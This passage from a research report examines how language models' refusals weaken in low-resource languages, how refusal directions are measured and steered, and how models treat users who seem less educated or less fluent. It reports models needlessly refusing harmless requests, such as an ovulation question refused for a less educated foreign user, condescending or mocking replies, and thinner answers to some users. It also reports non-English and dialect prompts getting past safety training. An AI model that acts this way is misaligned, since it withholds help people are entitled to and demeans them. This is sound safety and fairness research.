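Most of the rates in the last column are fairly close to 50%, so they may reflect confusion more than a willingness to agree. A model that couldn't read Khmer at all would presumably choose between the two replies almost at random, and so pick the agreeing one about half the time. This matters because a confused model would probably write nonsense, which is less dangerous than a clear "yes". Random choice is a weaker explanation for the worst cases, where models chose the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics. Even there, something odd about the translated replies could have led models to favor the agreeing one.

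For each language, two fluent volunteers reviewed the machine translations, and the two reviewers agreed about 90% of the time. That agreement rate doesn't measure how many of the translations were good.

Shah and colleagues say they tested only open models because commercial ones don't provide the probabilities they needed. To learn what a leading chatbot would tell the parent, researchers would have to collect its replies and have Hausa speakers read them.

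### Has the gap narrowed?

The first widely discussed evidence came from older models. According to Anyanwu and colleagues, researchers reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could comply with harmful requests in low-resource languages even though it refused them in English, and in 2024 that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

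The gap now seems to have closed in some major languages for at least one family of leading models, Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. In the model's system card (a report on its abilities and safety tests), Anthropic reports similar results in all seven languages. If anything, the usual gap was reversed, with English having the lowest rate of harmless replies.

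Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports tests in the same seven languages but gives only combined figures for them. Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.53% of harmful requests on Claude.ai. With no further instructions, the rate was 94.67% through the API, the service other companies use to build Claude into their products. People who use Claude through another company's app may therefore have less protection, depending on what that company adds.

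A combined figure can hide a serious problem in one language. If the seven languages had equal weight and all the failures were in Hindi, a combined rate of 99.53% would mean a Hindi rate of 96.7%, while 94.67% would mean a Hindi rate of only 62.7%. Such an extreme difference is unlikely, given the earlier results for Opus 4.6, but the published figure doesn't rule it out.

An average across languages can hide a poor result in one of them. Yong and colleagues recalculated results for Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, and found that it averaged 69.3% harmless answers across ten languages but 18.4% in Bengali. They recommend that developers report the result for the worst language as well as the average.

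Some of Fable 5.1's failures also show how hard it is to define a harmful answer. In one case, the model declined to name a dose for injecting a drug but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading can mark such an answer as a failure, even though it might prevent an injury to someone who was going to inject anyway.

The sections on harmful and harmless requests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show improvements over an earlier model. They don't break the results down by language, so readers can't tell whether Astra also improved in Hausa, for example.

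The evidence is more mixed for low-resource languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash did well in Yoruba, and the leading model in Gabriel and colleagues' small medical study gave no harmful answers in Hausa. Faruna's results suggest that Gemini 2.5 Flash did less well, but they are too uncertain to be conclusive.

The gap remains large in other models. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), models from several families refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The models may still have given useless answers to some of the requests they didn't refuse.

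So the gap is probably now very small for leading models in major languages, but it is still wide for small open models in low-resource ones. The case that matters most to the parent, a leading model used in a low-resource language, is also the least studied. None of these studies gave old and new versions of a leading chatbot the same requests in such a language, so we can't measure how quickly refusals there are improving.

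Part of the reason is how researchers choose languages. A survey by Yong and colleagues found that English-only safety papers outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% did not say they studied English, while every paper on another language named that language. Smaller languages mostly appeared in papers that covered many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages.

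The survey covered one group of conferences and ended in 2024, so it missed the recent studies of Hausa, Somali and Yoruba. It also examined developers' published reports on 24 highly ranked models. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five had a report that described safety training and testing in several languages.

### Refusing harmless requests

A parent asking about a dose is more likely to meet a needless refusal than dangerous help with a bomb. In leading models, needless refusals seem to be rare in major languages, though somewhat more common in some than in others. In its tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found these rates on harmless requests about sensitive subjects:

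| Language | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| Russian | 0.35% |
| English | 0.37% |
| French | 0.54% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.56% |
| Korean | 0.82% |
| Hindi | 1.06% |
| Arabic | 1.09% |

Needless refusals were rare in both languages, but Arabic speakers got them about three times as often, on about one request in 92 compared with one in 270 for English speakers. Fable 5.1 did better, with a combined rate of 0.34% on Claude.ai and 0% through the API.

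Some open models refuse far more. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which presents a template-based method for extending safety training to many languages, measured how often three models without that training refused harmless requests. Each request formed a minimal pair with a harmful request that it closely resembled.

| Language | Apertus | Olmo | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 14.3% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
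| Arabic | 7.5% | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| Bengali | 5.2% | 44.3% | 20.8% |
| Chinese | 8.6% | 10.2% | 5.9% |
| Czech | 7.0% | 47.9% | 11.3% |
| Dutch | 14.6% | 38.9% | 4.8% |

The amount of text available in a language doesn't predict these rates well. Olmo refused nearly half of the harmless requests in Czech but only 6.5% in Amharic, which has much less text available. Olmo may have refused so few Amharic requests because it didn't understand them. Llama refused more in Amharic than in any other language in the table, so how often Bengali or Amharic speakers have harmless requests refused would depend heavily on which model they use.

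The most troubling case is Aya 23 in Somali. Dahir found that it refused 34% of harmless requests but only 5% of harmful ones. Dahir labelled the replies to harmless requests by hand, while the judge model labelled most of the replies to harmful ones, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But if they are even roughly right, Aya 23 refused many ordinary Somali requests and rarely gave a clear refusal to dangerous ones.

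Other results, on harmless requests, are less worrying. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, models refused an average of 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, compared with 43.9% of harmful ones. *PowerBench* describes a 2026 study that found no clear difference between English and African languages in how often models refused harmless prompts.

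Whether a model refuses more in one language may also depend on the subject. According to *PowerBench*, Pan and Xu (2026) found that models developed in China refused questions about Chinese politics more often in Chinese than in English. *PowerBench*'s own requests were not about Chinese politics, and models refused them about as often in Chinese as they did on average across eight languages. A test on a single subject, such as medicine or politics, could therefore give the wrong impression of how often models refuse in a language.

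Refusal rates also depend on how difficult the requests are. Anthropic found its standard test too easy for recent models and wrote a harder one, in which some harmless requests came with long explanations of why the person was asking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04% of harmless English requests on the standard test and 8.50% on the harder one. It sometimes treated the extra detail as a sign that the user was inventing an excuse. Opus 4.6 refused 0.04% on the harder test. Anthropic ran the harder test only in English, so it doesn't show how the models would respond if, for example, a frightened parent explained at length in another language why a child needs medicine.

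## Why refusals weaken in some languages, and what training repairs

A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hausa for one of two reasons. In a recognition failure, the model doesn't internally distinguish the harmful Hausa request from a harmless one. In an action failure, it does distinguish them but still doesn't refuse. The user sees the same answer in both cases. A recognition failure probably calls for much more training in Hausa, whereas a small adjustment might fix an action failure.

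To tell the two apart, researchers have to examine the numbers inside the model. Most of this work therefore uses small open models, which anyone can download and inspect. It's unclear how much of it applies to the leading chatbots.

### How researchers find a refusal direction

A language model breaks text into tokens and converts each one into a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. Each list passes through a series of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B) that change the numbers. Researchers usually read the list at the last token of a request, because it can reflect everything that came before.

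They give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the lists for each set at one layer, and subtract:

Refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

Suppose each list had only two numbers. If harmless requests averaged (1, 2) and harmful ones averaged (4, 6), the direction from harmless to harmful would be (3, 4). A new request gets a score for how far its list lies in that direction, and a high score means it resembles the harmful requests.

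The subtraction picks up any difference between the two sets, including topic and style, so the name "refusal direction" can mislead. Some researchers call it a harmfulness direction. One way to test the direction is to add it to the numbers the model computes while processing a request. If the model then refuses more often, the direction has some influence on refusals.

Researchers can repeat the calculation in Hausa and compare the two directions. If the Hausa direction were (4, −3), it would be as long as the English one, so harmful and harmless Hausa requests would be just as far apart on average. But it would be at a right angle to the English direction, so any part of the model that responds only to the English direction would not respond to the Hausa one.

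### Little of the English signal in four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They built a dataset, LoDNA, from an English collection of requests that models should refuse. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the requests, then rewrote them as localised prompts.

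To measure how much of the English signal survived, the researchers calculated:

Retained component = (English direction · other direction) ÷ (English direction · English direction) × 100%

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. For the invented directions above, the top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0 and the bottom is 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25, so the retained component is 0%. For Llama and the literal Swahili translations, the real values were 4.73 and 17.32, which gives about 27%.

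| Language (literal translations) | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |

Every result except Llama's for Swahili is below 10%, and half are negative. A negative figure means harmful requests scored slightly lower than harmless ones on the English scale. Localising the requests changed the figures by about three percentage points at most, perhaps partly because some of the rewrites were small. In one Swahili request about opening a fake bank account, the only change was a different word for "fake".

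These results suggest a recognition failure but don't establish one. The published figures imply that Llama's Hausa direction was about 57% as long as its English one, close to the 59% for Swahili. So Llama's numbers did differ between the harmful and harmless Hausa texts, but in a direction almost unrelated to the English one.

Oppong and colleagues favour action failure as the explanation. They cite a Swahili reply in which Mistral agreed to find a buyer for stolen goods, and they argue that the model clearly understood the request. But their note beside the example records only "limited understanding".

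Other replies suggest a more basic problem, that the model can't write coherently in the user's language. Mistral declined a request in English to prescribe antidepressants and referred the user to a healthcare professional, but it answered the same request in Amharic by repeating strings that weren't real Amharic words. The Amharic user would miss the referral even if the model had detected the danger.

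The percentages are also hard to interpret because the harmless texts came from different kinds of sources. The English texts came from a set of safety prompts, the Twi texts from a collection of translated sentences, and those in the other languages from general instruction datasets. These differences may explain some of the mismatch between directions.

The researchers also calculated how likely the models were to begin a reply with a standard refusal phrase. The average was about 1% across all the languages and models, but it was 3.6% in Hausa and 0.2% in Swahili, even though Swahili retained more of the English signal on average. The measure favours short phrases and misses refusals in unexpected wording, so it isn't a good test of whether retaining more of the signal leads to more refusals.

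### A harm signal that doesn't produce a refusal

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* makes the opposite case. Its researchers estimated one direction from ten high-resource languages, then used it to score requests in 23 languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. They measured how well the scores separated harmful requests from harmless ones with a statistic called AUC:

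AUC = chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Most languages scored above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above 0.5. In several cases, the scores separated harmful requests from harmless ones well, even though the model rarely refused the harmful ones.

Harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, which may explain the missing refusals. Suppose a model tends to refuse requests that score above 10. Harmful English requests average 14 and harmless ones 4, while harmful Amharic requests average 8 and harmless ones 2. A cut-off of 5 could separate harmful from harmless Amharic requests, but the model would refuse few of the harmful ones. When the researchers added the direction, refusals rose in many low-resource settings, though those languages needed more of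 it than high-resource ones.

Researchers may be able to read a signal that the model doesn't use. Adding the direction partly addresses this concern by showing that the signal can influence refusals. But the harmless requests came from a collection of everyday instructions, so the direction might partly detect alarming vocabulary and could score a parent's question about an overdose as harmful.

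### Do the two findings conflict?

The papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because a low retained component is compatible with a high AUC. For example, if harmful requests score on average 100 points above harmless ones in English but only 8 points above in Twi, the retained component for Twi is 8%. But if scores within each Twi group typically vary by only 2 points, a harmful Twi request will still outscore a harmless one more than 99% of the time, which means the AUC is above 0.99.

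The negative values that Oppong and colleagues found for Amharic in both Llama and Qwen are harder to reconcile with the other study, whose scores separated harmful from harmless requests in every language. If harmful Amharic requests score lower than harmless ones on average, the AUC should normally be below 0.5. Both studies tested Amharic and Swahili on the same versions of the two models.

The difference in layers might explain this for Llama, since one study used layer 16 and the other layer 10. It's a weaker explanation for Qwen, where the studies used adjacent layers, 16 and 15. The harmless texts seem a more likely cause. The study with the high AUCs translated the same harmless requests into every language, whereas the other used different texts. The studies also used different harmful requests, and one estimated its direction from English alone.

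A better experiment would use matched pairs, such as "How much paracetamol is fatal?" and "How much paracetamol is safe?", written by native speakers of each language. Researchers would calculate both measures at every layer, once with the English direction and once with a direction estimated from the language being tested. They would check that the model could restate each request correctly. Finally, they would add the English direction and have native speakers read the replies.

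If no direction in the model's activations, even one estimated from Hausa, separated harmful from harmless requests in new Hausa pairs, that would be strong evidence of a recognition failure. If the English direction separated them, and adding it made the model refuse clearly in Hausa, and only the harmful requests, that would indicate an action failure. If only a Hausa direction separated them, that would mean the model registers the difference but doesn't connect it to the refusals it learned in English. The answer could easily vary by model and language.

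### Is the direction the same in every language?

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues reported that refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages. A direction taken from any language in which the model reliably refused harmful requests also worked in the others. But Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language of the 14 they studied, fitted the pattern poorly.

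Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. English had a silhouette score of 0.356, which measures how cleanly harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters. Values near 0 indicate heavy overlap. The table gives the scores for the added languages and the effect of adding the English direction.

| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful requests not refused | After adding the English direction |
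|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24% | 1% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92% | 43% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 88% | 41% |

The English direction almost completely repaired refusals in Belarusian but only about halved the failures in Tajik and Bashkir. This is consistent with the model recognizing harmful requests in Belarusian but failing to refuse them, and with something closer to a failure to recognize the harm in the other two languages. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would also start refusing harmless requests. The middle column may also include nonsense replies, as in the Somali tests.

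The Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, where Ivanova took the main measurements. It matched the English direction best around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction matched best around layers 20 to 25. Measuring only one layer can therefore miss a signal that exists at others, which is another reason for caution about the retained components at layer 16.

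Ivanova tested only one model and relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the machine translations. This check is least reassuring for Bashkir, which shares many loanwords with Russian but is a Turkic language.

### How an Indian model registers harm and refuses

Sarvam-30B is an open model built for English and the major Indian languages. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) gave it 100 harmful requests, each matched with a harmless twin, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The twins make it less likely that the harm direction merely reflected a difference in topic.

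At layer 11 of 19, the harm directions in English and the Indian languages were close to parallel, with a cosine of about 0.90 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The English direction was longer, at 37.4 versus 22 to 25. By Oppong and colleagues' formula, the Indian languages would retain roughly 53% to 60% of the English signal, far more than any African language in their study. Sarvam's developers built it for these languages, so this result is weak evidence about Hausa in a model trained on little Hausa.

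Sarvam-30B answered some harmful requests even though it detected the harm. Kompella and Mahajan found that the change in its activations when it refused was almost at a right angle to the harm direction and was largest in the last layers. So the model seems to detect harm in its middle layers and produce the refusal later, in a separate step.

The late step also differs more between languages. Each layer after the first has 128 small sub-networks, called experts, and the model uses six of them for each token. For each language, the researchers listed the ten experts whose use was most closely related to harm. At layer 11, English shared five to seven of them with each Indian language, but by the last layer it shared at most two. The researchers describe this as a candidate explanation for why the model can register harm similarly in all six languages but refuse less reliably in some, though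 the evidence is only a correlation.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated model, showed a similar pattern of experts. However, the adjustments that restored refusals in Sarvam-30B worked less well in Qwen, and the researchers didn't repeat the test of how refusals develop as the model writes.

### Adjusting a model without retraining it

If a model already represents a request as harmful, developers may be able to restore refusals without more safety training. Kompella and Mahajan added Sarvam's harm direction at every step while the model generated a reply. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. With a random direction of the same size, it refused about 13% of those harmful requests.

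They also halved the output of one component in the last layer that was working against refusals. This recovered 54% of the missing refusals but made the model about 9% worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity. That test used text from English Wikipedia, so it doesn't show how the change affected the model's Hindi or Tamil.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* describes a repair that adds the direction only when a simple classifier marks a request as harmful. The researchers trained the classifier on the model's internal numbers and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2% on average, and refusals of harmless ones rose from about 10% to 12.7%.

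The rise in needless refusals is small, but harmless requests are presumably far more common than harmful ones. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, the repaired model would refuse about two more of those and about 28 more of the 990 harmless ones. That could be worthwhile for requests about weapons but not for questions about children's medicine. The rise was larger than average for Qwen in Yoruba, where refusals of harmless requests went from an already high 39.8% to 48.6%.

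The method also left many failures in Amharic. The classifier marked 83.6% of harmful Amharic requests to Qwen as harmful, but Qwen still didn't refuse 52.1% of all the requests after the researchers added the direction. The researchers told the judge model to count garbled replies as non-refusals, so some of these replies may have been nonsense. Adding the direction strengthens the harm signal, but it can't teach a model enough Amharic to write a refusal.

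### Is English training enough for other European languages?

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tests whether safety training in English protects users of other languages. Its dataset, RefusEU, covers 12 European languages. Each training example contains a harmful request, a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to avoid, for use in direct preference optimisation.

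The researchers started with versions of Llama that no longer refused reliably, so that any improvement would come from the new training. They trained separate copies on different languages and tested each copy with 1,400 harmful requests per language. The table shows the share of these requests that received harmful answers. The six "lower-resource" languages were Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which all have much more text available than Hausa.

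| Training languages | Examples | Llama 8B, all languages | Llama 70B, all languages | Llama 70B, lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.38% | 67.93% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52% | 5.12% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20% | 2.89% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.13% | 2.01% | 2.86% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 3.52% | 0.47% | 0.77% |

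Training in English alone removed most of the harmful answers, but the larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian requests and 13.5% of Slovak ones, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training in all 12 languages.

The 12-language set had 12 times as many examples, so its advantage might come partly from the amount of training. The experiment didn't test this by training a copy on 34,668 English examples. But more English might not have helped much, because the English-only copy already gave harmful answers to only 0.05% of English requests.

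In the smaller model, training in English alone led to fewer harmful answers than training in all 12 languages. But it also made the model much less likely to reply in the user's language. For example, the share of Slovak requests that got a Slovak reply fell from about 74% to 23%. A Slovak speaker in despair may get nothing useful from an English refusal. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a similar problem. It gave harmful answers less than 2% of the time but nearly always refused in English.

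Training on a related language helped in some cases. After training only in Portuguese, the smaller model gave harmful answers to 2.1% of Spanish requests. After training only in Latvian, it gave harmful answers to 35% of English requests. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, training on Hausa examples might help with related Chadic languages, but nobody has shown that it would.

RefusEU also mostly covers harm to people other than the user. Only 35 of the 2,889 training examples in each language concern suicide and self-harm, compared with 350 each for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. The preferred reply is always a refusal, so the examples can't teach a model to tell a parent what dose is safe and include a clear warning.

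### Training less than 1% of a model

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, tried to improve refusals by changing only the parts of a model that produce them. They looked for neurons, the individual units of the model, that contributed more to refusals than to ordinary answers, then traced the connections between these neurons from layer to layer. They call these connections safety pathways. Before these changes, responses tended to be safer in languages whose pathways overlapped more with the English ones. This fits the idea that prompts in some languages fail to trigger refusals the model has already learned.

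The researchers translated English examples of safe refusals into the other languages and trained the model on all of them, but updated only the English pathways. In Llama 3.1 8B, these made up 0.71% of the parameters. The table shows how often that model gave harmful answers to two sets of harmful requests.

| Language | AdvBench-x, before | AdvBench-x, after | MultiJail, before | MultiJail, after |
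|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5% | 0.6% | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Bengali | 40.1% | 2.1% | 49.5% | 10.8% |
| Swahili | 48.6% | 1.4% | 37.8% | 5.7% |

Choosing the right pathways may account for only a small part of these large improvements. Updating random pathways of the same size in Llama reduced the average rate on AdvBench-x across 12 languages from 20.9% to 1.6%, compared with 0.9% for the chosen pathways and 0.7% for LoRA, a standard method that trains a small add-on to the model. The choice mattered more in Gemma 2 9B, where random pathways reduced the rate on MultiJail only from 10.9% to 9.6%, while the chosen ones reduced it to 2.5%. LoRA did as well as the chosen pathways in that test.

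In another test on Gemma, Miao and colleagues left one language out of the training each time, then tested the model in that language. The average rate on MultiJail across five languages still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. It fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali. A developer without safety examples in Hausa might get some benefit from training in other languages, provided the model already understands Hausa.

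The effect on harmless requests was mixed. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3 8B. On ordinary exam questions in several languages, refusals stayed below 1% in all three models.

XSTest is in English, and exam questions rarely look dangerous, so neither test shows whether the training would make a model refuse a worried parent's question in Swahili. To find out, researchers could ask Swahili speakers to write harmless questions about doses, overdoses and poisons, then compare the model's replies before and after training.

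## How AI models treat users who seem less educated or less fluent

A chatbot can give two parents different replies to the same question in the same language because one of them makes spelling mistakes, or said in an earlier conversation that they left school at twelve. Details like these can change how much the chatbot explains, what it recommends and whether it answers.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested how GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B treat users who seem less educated or less fluent. The researchers asked each model 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions, all multiple choice. They asked each question both alone and after short biographies of the user. The users included a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston and Alexei, from a Russian village, who wrote,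 "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" The researchers counted a response as a refusal if the model didn't choose any of the answers.

The refusal rates in the table are averages over all the biographies of each kind. The science scores come from a smaller comparison in which the users' hobbies and other details were identical and the foreign users were Iranian.

| Biography | Claude refused | Claude, science correct | GPT-4, science correct | Llama, science correct |
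|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61% | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 3.32% | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77% | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude refused far more often only when the user was both foreign and less educated. It refused less educated Americans slightly less often than users with no biography. GPT-4 almost never refused, and its science scores barely changed in this comparison, though they fell by two or three percentage points with another set of less educated users. Llama did worse with every biography than with none, and worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one, so putting any biography before the question may have hurt its performance.

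Some of Claude's refusals withheld ordinary health information. It refused to tell a less educated foreign user when ovulation usually occurs in the menstrual cycle, and suggested discussing the subject with a doctor. It answered the same question correctly for the other users. A study that counted only referrals to doctors would score this reply as a success.

### How often was Claude condescending?

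Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending, patronising or mocking language in Claude's responses to less educated users 43.74% of the time, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. It's unclear whether these are percentages of refusals or of all responses. Both the paper and MIT News' *Study*, an article from the researchers' university, describe an analysis of refusals. If the 43.74% covers only refusals, and the share was the same for foreign users as for Americans, Claude gave condescending refusals to about 5% of the questions from less educated foreigners (43.74% of the 10.9% it refused). If it covers all responses, condescension was about nine times as common.

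Of seven condescending responses that the researchers picked at random, five gave some kind of answer, including one that told the user, "Bar graph is right answer." Either the paper's count of condescending responses included questions that Claude answered, or the scoring treated some answers as refusals. The examples don't show which.

Some of the mockery may have occurred because the model treated the user's biography as a role to play, which might happen when a prompt gives "Hello, my name is Alexei" followed by an exam question. Asked about investing, Claude replied in broken English about how people live "in my village", as if it were the villager. But role-play can't explain the replies that addressed the user as a separate person, such as one that declined because the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

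### Would real users get the same treatment?

Few people introduce themselves like Alexei before asking a question. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies are caricatures and may exaggerate the results. All the questions were in English, and the models tested are more than two years old.

The researchers also adapted real biographies of PhD students from university websites. With these biographies, Claude answered 91% to 93% of science questions correctly for Iranian students and 95% for Americans. This gap is much smaller than the one for less educated users, but the students were all highly educated, so the comparison doesn't show how Claude would treat a less educated user with a realistic biography.

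Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested whether the way a model learns about a user matters. They signalled users' age, gender or race to seven models in six ways and looked for differences between groups in 24 comparisons. When users stated their identity in the message, as Alexei did, 20 of the 24 comparisons showed a significant difference. When the model saw only earlier conversations that real people had written, 9 did. When the model's background instructions included a name, 1 did. Biographies therefore probably overstate how differently models treat real users, although this study did not vary education.

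Even the direction of a bias can depend on how a prompt signals who the user is. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues asked models for medical, legal and salary advice in 14.8 million prompts that signalled race or gender. GPT-5.2's legal advice was more favourable to Black users than to white users with some signals and less favourable with others. Across all the models, the type of signal (a name, a dialect, past conversations or a label) changed the advice more than the race it indicated.

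Haq and Saldías (2026) built on the 2024 study in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They asked two small open models, Qwen and Gemma, to complete sentences from Wikipedia. In some prompts they stated the user's race or nationality, and in others they wrote the instruction in a dialect. Qwen never refused. Gemma refused more often when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be white. It hardly ever refused when the instruction was in Singlish, the English of Singapore. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training.

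By the paper's counts, about 98% of Gemma's refusals were evasions such as asking for the full prompt, which is a reasonable response to half a sentence. Gemma gave 630 of these evasions when the user claimed to be Black in a biography. Without a biography, it gave 116 when the instruction was in African American English and 95 when it was in standard English. Leaving out the biography therefore seems to account for most of the drop, and African American English by itself didn't reduce refusals.

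Spelling and tone can also affect the medical advice that models give. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered about 200 patient messages without changing the medical facts, then gave both versions to four models, including GPT-4. The rate at which the models cut back on recommending a visit rose by 1.9 percentage points with typos, 4.0 with extra spaces and 3.8 with more dramatic language. The dramatic language also increased mistakes about who needed a visit, while the typos didn't clearly do so. A frightened parent who writes emotionally could therefore be more likely to miss a referral than one who spells badly. However, a small Llama model made the language more dramatic, and real patients may write differently.

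### What newer models leave out

None of these later studies gave current models the original biographies and questions, so no direct replication shows whether the refusals have disappeared. The closest evidence from 2026 suggests that leading models answer people who seem less educated but leave more out of their answers.

Xu and colleagues worded each of 60 low-risk medical questions in both more and less technical language and put them to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models. The models answered every question, and medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 replies. But replies to the less technical versions contained less of the key information and fewer concrete next steps. Users would struggle to notice these omissions, because what the replies did say appeared to be accurate.

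Part of the difference may be reasonable. One of the original questions asks how osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone, become more active after menopause. Someone who asks in everyday words why older women's bones get weak may not want to read about osteoclasts, yet Xu and colleagues scored both replies against the same checklist. Leaving out next steps is harder to excuse, since someone who doesn't know the medical terms needs them at least as much as someone who does.

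People who claim expertise can also get less complete answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models how to quit smoking on behalf of 12 invented users, including a 40-year-old office manager with no medical background and a lung specialist of the same age. They counted how many of seven basic facts, such as withdrawal symptoms and nicotine replacement, each reply contained. In five of the six models, experts got fewer facts than novices. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave experts an average of 2.7 facts and novices 4.2. Its replies to experts weren't any longer, so it doesn't seem to have replaced the basics with more detail.

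This result is the opposite of the 2024 study's, in which less educated users did worse. The two are compatible, because an office manager who writes fluent English isn't much like Alexei. But the new result is evidence against the idea that models always give the best answers to the most educated users.

The effect of weak English seems to be fairly small. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), Zhou, Lin and Jurgens tested 34 open models on simulated non-native English prompts, most of which asked for help with writing. When an aspect of the user's English was one point better on a four-point scale, the reply scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher out of five. By comparison, making the model ten times larger added about 0.21 points. The least fluent prompts may also have been vaguer and given the models less information, since one of the aspects was how well the user developed their ideas. In *RedVox*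 (2026), six of eight speech models responded worse to non-native English speakers by a statistically significant margin, but for most models the difference was negligible in size.

Some refusals still occur. *Mizan* (2026) tested 27 systems on Iraqi Arabic, including the meaning of everyday words such as "khosh". Claude Fable 5 refused 6 of 50 harmless comprehension questions in Iraqi Arabic and none in Standard Arabic, while the other 26 systems refused nothing. Two of those were Claude models without Fable's extra safety measures, so those measures are a likelier cause than poor Arabic. With only 50 questions, the true refusal rate could be from about 5% to 24%. A test in Standard Arabic alone would have missed the problem, and people with little schooling are presumably the most likely to write in dialect.

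### Adapting the reply to the reader

There are two main policies for helping people who read poorly. The chatbot can tailor its wording to what the reader seems able to understand, or it can write plainly for everyone.

The best argument for tailoring is that people need different things. A nurse who asks about paracetamol may want the dose per kilogram and the effect of liver disease, while a tired parent may need one number and one warning. Many of the Shreveport patients took in only the first part of a long label, so a shorter reply could protect similar patients better than a complete one.

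But tailoring requires the chatbot to guess from poor clues how well the person reads. The Hausa-speaking parent dictates the question, so the chatbot receives text with no spelling mistakes and might conclude that the parent reads well. A doctor who is new to English might type a clumsy sentence and get a reply written for a child. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found that models infer who users are from stereotyped clues. For some groups, the inference persisted even after the user stated a different identity.

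A chatbot that guesses users' reading ability fairly accurately would still misjudge many people. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users read poorly, and the chatbot classifies 80% of each group correctly (these numbers are invented). It would simplify its replies for 160 of the 200 weak readers and give the other 40 text they can't understand. It would also simplify replies for 160 of the 800 good readers, so half of the people who got simplified replies wouldn't need them. Simplifying unnecessarily would do little harm if the simple version contained the same facts, but Xu and colleagues' results suggest that it often wouldn't.

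Remembering users could improve the guesses, because the chatbot would have more to go on than one message. So far, memory doesn't reliably improve the replies:

- In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), a remembered profile changed how well 11 of 15 models understood emotional situations, nearly always for the worse.
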